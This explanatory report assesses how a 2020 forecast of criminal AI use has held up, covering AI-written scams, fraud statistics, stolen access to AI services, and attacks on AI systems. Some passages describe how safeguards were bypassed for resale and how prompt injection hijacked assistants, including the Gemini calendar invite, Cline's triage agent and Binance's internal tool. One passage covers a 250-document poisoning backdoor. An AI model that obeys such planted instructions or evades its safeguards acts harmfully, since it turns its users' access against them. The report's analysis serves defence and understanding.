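They were right about the technology, but comparing it to deepfakes understated its importance, since by their own account deepfakes had so far done little for criminals. Machine-written text spread faster than deepfakes. In 2025 researchers from Columbia University and the security company Barracuda estimated that AI wrote 51% of the spam they examined from April of that year, but only 14% of the emails used in business email compromise. They relied on software trained to tell human from machine writing, which is an uncertain method,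 and spam includes a lot of ordinary advertising. The gap still makes sense, because someone who sends millions of emails gains more from automatic writing than someone who sends one careful request to an accountant. Machine-written phishing and spam are graded *widespread*.

The report also predicted that scammers would automate their conversations with victims. A model would handle the first three or so emails and pick out the people most likely to pay, which would reduce the scammers' largest expense, staff. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel et al., 2025), a study of romance scams that lead to fake cryptocurrency investments, tested part of this idea. The researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations and learned that language models were already widely used there. In a week-long blind test, 46% of participants complied with a request from an AI agent,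 while 18% complied with one from a human operator.

The FBI reports that criminal groups in Southeast Asia still run most cryptocurrency investment scams with the forced labour of trafficked people. These scams cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. Scammers widely use AI to draft and translate messages, but there is much less evidence that it has replaced the people who send them. One explanation is that forced labour is cheap, so gangs save less by automating than ordinary businesses would.

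### What the official figures count

The FBI included AI in its annual figures for the first time in the 2025 edition. It labelled 22,364 complaints, with losses of $893 million, as "AI Related". These made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses.

The label covers complaints that referred to AI, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. The count can miss victims who never realised they were talking to a chatbot, and the FBI says it may be too low. It can also include victims who mentioned AI only because the scammer was promoting an "AI trading" scheme that contained no AI.

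AI seems to have made little difference to who loses money to internet crime. People aged 60 and over accounted for $352 million of the AI-related losses, or 39%, according to AARP, the American association for older people. They reported about 37% of losses from all internet crime. These figures cast doubt on the common belief that AI scams mainly hurt older people.

Interpol's figure is far higher. Interpol (2026) said in an August 2026 statement that AI was "enabling" 55% of reported cybercrime in Africa. The underlying report draws on a survey that 36 of 49 African member countries answered and on data from security companies, including TrendAI. "Enabling" could cover even a scam email that a chatbot had only corrected, and an American victim of such an email would have no reason to mention AI to the FBI. This difference in counting probably explains most of the gap between 2% and 55%.

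Interpol also reports that cybercrime losses in Africa rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, while the number of known victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. It attributes the rise in victims mainly to AI-assisted scams, stolen passwords and automated social engineering. The average loss hardly changed, at about $5,500 per victim. Automation would increase the number of known victims without raising the average loss, but so would better reporting.

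Europol's 2025 assessment of organised crime describes online fraud as increasingly driven by AI-powered social engineering. Europol based this judgement on what national police forces told it, and gave no count of such frauds.

### What fraudsters discuss on Dread

Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) looked at the question from the fraudsters' side in *All the Pieces Matter!*. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments, made between February 2018 and January 2026, from Dread, a large English-language forum on the dark web. They began with the forum's main fraud board, followed its references to other boards, and kept nine. They assigned each board to one of six stages of a fraud and searched for 32 AI-related terms, such as "ChatGPT" and "deepfake".

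| Stage | Subject of the boards | Posts and comments mentioning AI | Share of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen card details | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Fraud methods | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Attacks on banks | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Money laundering | 5 | 0.04% |

Monthly mentions of AI rose about twentyfold after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The first mention on the banking board came 18 months after the release, and on the laundering board after 27 months. Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that AI has saturated the early, knowledge-building stages but barely touched the later ones.

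"Saturated" is too strong a word, because the topic appeared in only about one in a hundred posts and comments even on the hacking board. The split between early and late stages is also less clear than they suggest. Relative to board size, AI came up about as often on the boards for forged documents as on those for fraud methods, and twice as often as on those for stolen cards. The hacking board stands out, with 62% of all the mentions.

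As with the Cambridge-led study of hacking forums, what people discuss is only a rough guide to what they use. Sundriyal and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether fraudsters have little use for AI in the later stages, are slow to adopt it there, or simply don't discuss it on a semi-public forum. Posts on Dread also reveal little about the gangs behind the largest AI-related losses. In both studies, however, AI has become a familiar subject among smaller fraudsters but does not dominate their work.

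### Songs played by bots

One of the 2020 report's smaller findings, which has held up surprisingly well, was that people on underground forums were advertising bots that played chosen songs on Spotify to earn royalties. The bots posed as many listeners at once and mixed in other songs to imitate a person's taste.

In 2024, US prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with taking more than $10 million in royalties. By his own estimate in 2017, he had 1,040 accounts that each played about 636 songs a day. At half a cent per play, that came to $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. He needed a huge catalogue because a billion plays of one song would look suspicious unless, perhaps, they were spread over thousands of songs. According to prosecutors, he got hundreds of thousands of songs from an AI music company.

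The streaming service Deezer has reported the same pattern across its catalogue. It said in 2026 that fully AI-generated tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams, but that up to 85% of the streams of such tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. Streaming fraud with AI is therefore widespread. AI has proved at least as useful for generating the music as for imitating listeners, which is how the forum sellers used it in 2020.

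## Have criminals attacked AI systems themselves?

Yes, although the most common attack is to steal someone's access to an AI service and use or resell it, leaving the victim with the bill. The 2020 report gave far more space to tricks that make an AI system misinterpret images or sounds, but criminals have used few of them.

### Stolen access and criminal chatbots

In 2020 the concern about cloud AI services was that malware might use them. Europol, UNICRI and Trend Micro found no malware that did, either in Trend Micro's records of analysed malware or in reports of connections from customers' computers. They thought cost or the risk of exposure might be deterring criminals.

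When criminals steal access to an AI system, the victim pays for its use and the trail leads first to the victim's account. In May 2024 Sysdig described intruders who used stolen cloud credentials to run language models at a company's expense. It calculated that this could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day in the worst case.

Microsoft took one such group to court in December 2024. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, had collected customers' stolen access keys to its Azure OpenAI service, built software to get around the safeguards, and sold the keys and software together. Some buyers used them to make sexual images of celebrities. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. After it seized a website the group relied on, some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, so such groups still risk exposure. Several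 security companies have described the same trade, and it rates as *widespread*.

Most "criminal" chatbots also depend on commercial models. Ciancaglini and Sancho found no home-grown model running on criminals' own machines at the end of 2025. Sellers use a model from a company such as Google or OpenAI, bypass its safeguards and give it a sinister name. KawaiiGPT, which is free, relies on DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2. Many unrelated sellers have borrowed the name of WormGPT, a service from 2023. One of them claims to have raised more than $3 million from 147 investors, an average of over $20,000 each, for an "unconstrained" model. Ciancaglini and Sancho are sceptical of this claim.

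Their economic explanation is convincing, because training a competitive model is very expensive and the uncensored models that anyone can download are weaker than the commercial ones. They also describe a market that has settled around a few lasting sellers, even though the Cambridge-led study found that tricks for bypassing safeguards often fail within days. Some criminals may pay a service because they need it to keep finding new tricks. Selling access to models with their safeguards bypassed is *widespread* too.

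### Spoken commands and hidden instructions

The 2020 report describes an attack in which a criminal plays a command to a smart assistant through someone else's speaker, without having to break into the assistant. Some internet-connected speakers accept commands from anyone who can reach them, and the search engine Shodan makes them easy to find. The command can even be inaudible to people. If the assistant controls the heating or the door lock, the attacker can control it too.

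Burger King had already shown the basic weakness in 2017, with a television advert that asked Google Home about the Whopper and set off devices in viewers' homes. As a crime, the speaker attack is *demonstrated only*. Burglars have little reason to use it, because they can break into most houses with a crowbar, while the attack requires a house with an exposed speaker, an assistant within earshot and a lock that the assistant can open.

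The report did not describe prompt injection, an attack on newer AI assistants in which the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document that the victim's assistant will later read. The attack can work because a language model receives its user's request and the material it reads as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. The attacker doesn't need the victim's password, because the assistant already has access to the victim's accounts.

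In August 2025 the researchers Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair demonstrated this on a home in Tel Aviv. They hid instructions in a Google Calendar invitation, which Google's Gemini assistant read when the user asked it to summarise the week's events. The instructions were to act after the user's next ordinary reply, such as "thanks". Gemini then switched off the lights, opened the shutters and turned on the boiler. The researchers had warned Google in February, and Google added defences.

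A real attack followed in February 2026. Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant, used an AI agent to sort the problem reports that users posted on its public page. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could put instructions in a report's title to take over the agent and obtain the credentials for publishing Cline's software. According to Khan, someone else found his test and used the technique. The attacker published an unauthorised version of the software, which people downloaded about 4,000 times in eight hours. It installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, so the damage was slight, but the attacker could have used the same access to distribute a program that steals passwords. The rating for prompt injection is therefore *isolated cases*.

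### The Binance theft

A hijacked AI tool also played a part in what may be the largest financial theft ever. On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The FBI blamed the North Korean group TraderTraitor, but North Korea denied the accusation.

Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop. The company's fuller report of 3 November described a five-month operation. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, and Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, give these steps:

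- **June:** An engineer on the wallet team clicked a malicious search advert and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a tool for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he and his colleagues did.
- **September:** A fake project director approached a second engineer through a recruitment site. After several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, the engineer downloaded a coding test onto his work computer. It contained malware that his security software missed.
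- **20 October:** From that computer, the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to compromise the machines of two wallet engineers, one of whom was the target from June.
- **29 October:** They used credentials stolen from one wallet engineer to run a malicious script from the other's computer. Within four minutes, five of Binance's internet-connected wallets had sent them 233 million units of the currency XRP, and they took other currencies as well.

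By 3 November about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, had been frozen or intercepted.

Commentators disagreed about how much AI had to do with the theft. The day after it happened, before Binance had published its findings, Sinkewicz (2026), in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, reported Eric Schiffer's view that it signalled a wave of AI hacking. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reported that security experts believed North Korean hackers used AI to research targets and deceive them. It is plausible that they generally do this, but that isn't evidence that they did it here. The video call would have been an obvious place to use a deepfake, but the published steps of the attack do not mention one.

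Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, took the opposite view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He argued that the new element was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. The poisoned download, fake recruiter and stolen credentials were familiar, and "none of it required a model". Segal's company sells software that looks for suspicious activity on video calls, but his main advice was to run strangers' code on a disposable virtual machine, which costs nothing. That makes him more credible than someone recommending his own product.

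Segal is probably right about the attackers' methods, but it is unclear what part Binance's own tool played. The attackers may have fed it hidden instructions or simply used its existing access to other engineers' machines. If they only used its access, an ordinary remote-control program with the same permissions would have worked just as well. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that permissions were at least part of the problem. The headline *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) is an overstatement, since the malware arrived through a search advert and a fake job test.

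Segal also called this the first large incident to raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as large, because in August 2025 attackers published tampered versions of Nx, a popular programming tool, which instructed AI assistants already installed on victims' computers to search for passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Turning a victim's AI tools against them is graded *isolated cases*, regardless of how much money one case involved.

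### Poisoned data and tampered models

In February 2020 the artist Simon Weckert publicised a stunt in which he pulled a cart of 99 phones along streets in Berlin. Google Maps estimates traffic from the movement of phones, so it treated the cart as 99 slow cars, showed a jam on an empty street and sent drivers elsewhere. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol warned that criminals could use the same idea to mislead any system that relies on its sensors.

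Weckert gave the system false readings, and the effect ended when he took the phones away. Strictly speaking, this was not data poisoning, which corrupts the examples a model learns from and can cause errors that remain long after the attacker has gone. The report links the two by arguing that false readings end up in the data for the next round of training. This can happen, but the claim that a model "only has to be tricked a small number of times" is too sweeping, because whether that is enough depends on how the developer selects and checks the data.

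The best example of criminals trying to poison an AI system predates the 2020 report. Google's Elie Bursztein wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to corrupt Gmail's spam filter by marking huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Poisoning is therefore graded *isolated cases*.

Later experiments suggest that poisoning a model's training data could be easier than people assumed. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models of different sizes on data that included poisoned documents. About 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared in the prompt. The number hardly changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), although the largest was trained on far more text. An attacker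 may therefore need a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the data. But gibberish is fairly harmless, and the experiment did not show that the same number of documents would produce behaviour more useful to a criminal. Some data poisoning is protest rather than crime. Artists have used a program called Nightshade to alter their pictures so that they damage image generators trained on them without permission.

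In one of the report's scenarios under "pollution", a gang works out which transactions a bank's fraud software blocks, then keeps just below the limit, without corrupting any data. The report suggests catching this with Benford's law, under which the first digit in many natural collections of numbers is *d* with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*). About 30.1% of the numbers should start with 1 and only 4.6% with 9. If a bank flags payments of $10,000 and a gang sends hundreds of payments of $9,500, far too many will start with 9. The check is easy to run, but a gang can defeat it by varying its amounts.

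The report also forecast that malware would tamper with models on victims' computers, where the change could pass for a routine update. In 2023 the company Mithril Security showed that small, hidden changes are possible. It edited an open language model to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon while leaving most other answers intact, then uploaded the model under a name resembling the real developer's. There is no known case of criminals altering a victim's model this way, so the forecast is *demonstrated only*.

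Criminals have found a simpler way to misuse model files, because some common formats can carry code that runs as soon as someone loads the model. In 2024 the security company JFrog found about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, although some looked like researchers' tests. A clearer attack came in May 2025, when ReversingLabs found packages disguised as tools from Alibaba's AI laboratory, with malware that steals information hidden inside model files. People downloaded the packages about 1,600 times before they were removed.

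Malicious model files are rated *isolated cases*, but they do not fulfil the forecast, because they attack the computer and do not change the model's decisions. The 2020 report proposed using a checksum to reveal whether a file has changed. This would catch later tampering, but not a file that was already malicious when the victim downloaded it. File formats that store only numbers and cannot run code protect better against such files.

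### Voice checks at banks

Some banks identify telephone customers by voice. Software turns a recording of the customer into measurements, called a voiceprint, and compares later calls with it. The 2020 report credited such systems with cutting account takeovers by up to 90%, but warned that voice cloning could undermine them.

In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used a cloned voice to get into his own Lloyds Bank account, and in 2024 the BBC's Shari Vahl used one to get into her accounts at Santander and Halifax. Also in 2023, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo defeated some voice-checking systems up to 99% of the time within six attempts. They had less success against Amazon's system, where a single four-second attack worked 10% of the time.

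These tests do not show that thieves could empty accounts as easily. Cox knew his own date of birth, for instance, and getting into an account by phone doesn't necessarily let a caller move money out of it. No bank appears to have publicly confirmed a loss from a cloned voice that defeated its voiceprint check, so the grade is *demonstrated only*. Banks have little reason to publicize such losses, and the recorded cloned-voice frauds mostly fooled people rather than software.

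Banks have been slow to give up voice checks. After Cox's test, Lloyds defended its system as one layer of security among several. OpenAI recommended in 2024 that banks phase out voice authentication, and in July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as authorisation for moving large sums. It is no longer reasonable to rely on voice alone, though it is reasonable to use it alongside other evidence, such as the customer's phone and recent behaviour.

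### Cars, drones, faces and trading

The report's physical scenarios have produced more research and protest than crime. The grades below cover criminal or otherwise hostile attacks only.

| Scenario | Grade | Closest real event | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered road signs | Demonstrated only | Tape on a speed sign misled a car's camera, 2020 | Research |
| Trapped self-driving cars | Demonstrated only | Activists stopped San Francisco robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, 2023 | Protest |
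| Streets flooded with hired cars | Isolated cases | False orders sent dozens of Yandex taxis to one part of Moscow, 2022 | Political hacking |
| Hijacked drones | Demonstrated only | A University of Texas team misdirected a drone with false GPS signals, 2012 | Research |
| Evading face recognition | Demonstrated only | Patterned glasses made software mistake one person for another, 2016 | Research |
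| Manipulated trading algorithms | Isolated cases | Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty to deceiving other traders with fake orders, 2016 | Crime |
| Bank or fund insiders | Isolated cases | US prosecutors charged a researcher at the hedge fund Two Sigma, 2025 | Alleged crime |

Researchers at McAfee, a security company, stuck a short strip of black tape on the "3" of a 35 mph speed sign, and the camera in a 2016 Tesla read it as 85. According to the 2020 report, this happened 58% of the time. Image-recognition models learn whatever patterns separate their training pictures, which need not be the patterns people use, so a small change in the right place can alter the answer. However, the tape did not fool a newer version of the camera, and it's hard to see how a criminal would make money from the trick.

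Trapping self-driving cars has more obvious criminal uses. The artist James Bridle drew two rings of salt around a car to imitate road markings, with a broken line outside and a solid line inside. A car that obeys the rules can enter across the broken line but cannot leave across the solid one. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol imagined criminals trapping enough cars to delay the police during a bank robbery. They said that fewer than one vehicle in 100 would be enough, but did not show how they arrived at that figure.

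They also suggested using stolen credit cards to summon a crowd of hired cars. The Moscow incident was similar, but the taxis had human drivers and the attackers tricked the ordering system. In 2025 a San Francisco prankster, Riley Walz, had 50 people order Waymo robotaxis to the same dead-end street. Waymo suspended pick-ups nearby until morning.

The report suggested that thieves could use false radio signals, a hijacked SIM card or a painted landing mark to capture parcels delivered by drone, or to make someone else's drone carry drugs. Smugglers have instead flown their own drones into prisons, which is simpler and needs no attack on an AI system. Wearing a mask is likewise a simpler way for a robber to evade face recognition than the clown make-up the report discusses, which makes software misplace the jawline. The report notes that systems that measure depth, such as Apple's Face ID,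 are harder to fool.

Financial markets have produced real crimes, though not always against AI. The report mentions private investors who "crack the algorithms" of an electronic marketplace. This appears to refer to two Norwegian day traders who worked out how a broker's program adjusted its prices and profited from it. If so, it's a poor example of crime, because Norway's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2012. Sarao's case is a stronger example. He placed large orders that he intended to cancel, and other traders' software treated them as real supply and demand, though much of that software followed fixed rules rather than learning from data.

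In the report's insider scenario, a bank's data scientist secretly builds a trading model for personal gain, buying shares before the bank does and selling after its purchases push up the price. The closest real case is that of Two Sigma researcher Jian Wu. Prosecutors say he secretly changed settings in the fund's trading models to make his work look more valuable and get a bigger bonus, rather than to profit from trades. As in the report's scenario, few colleagues were in a position to notice what he had changed. Two Sigma repaid clients $165 million for the harm.
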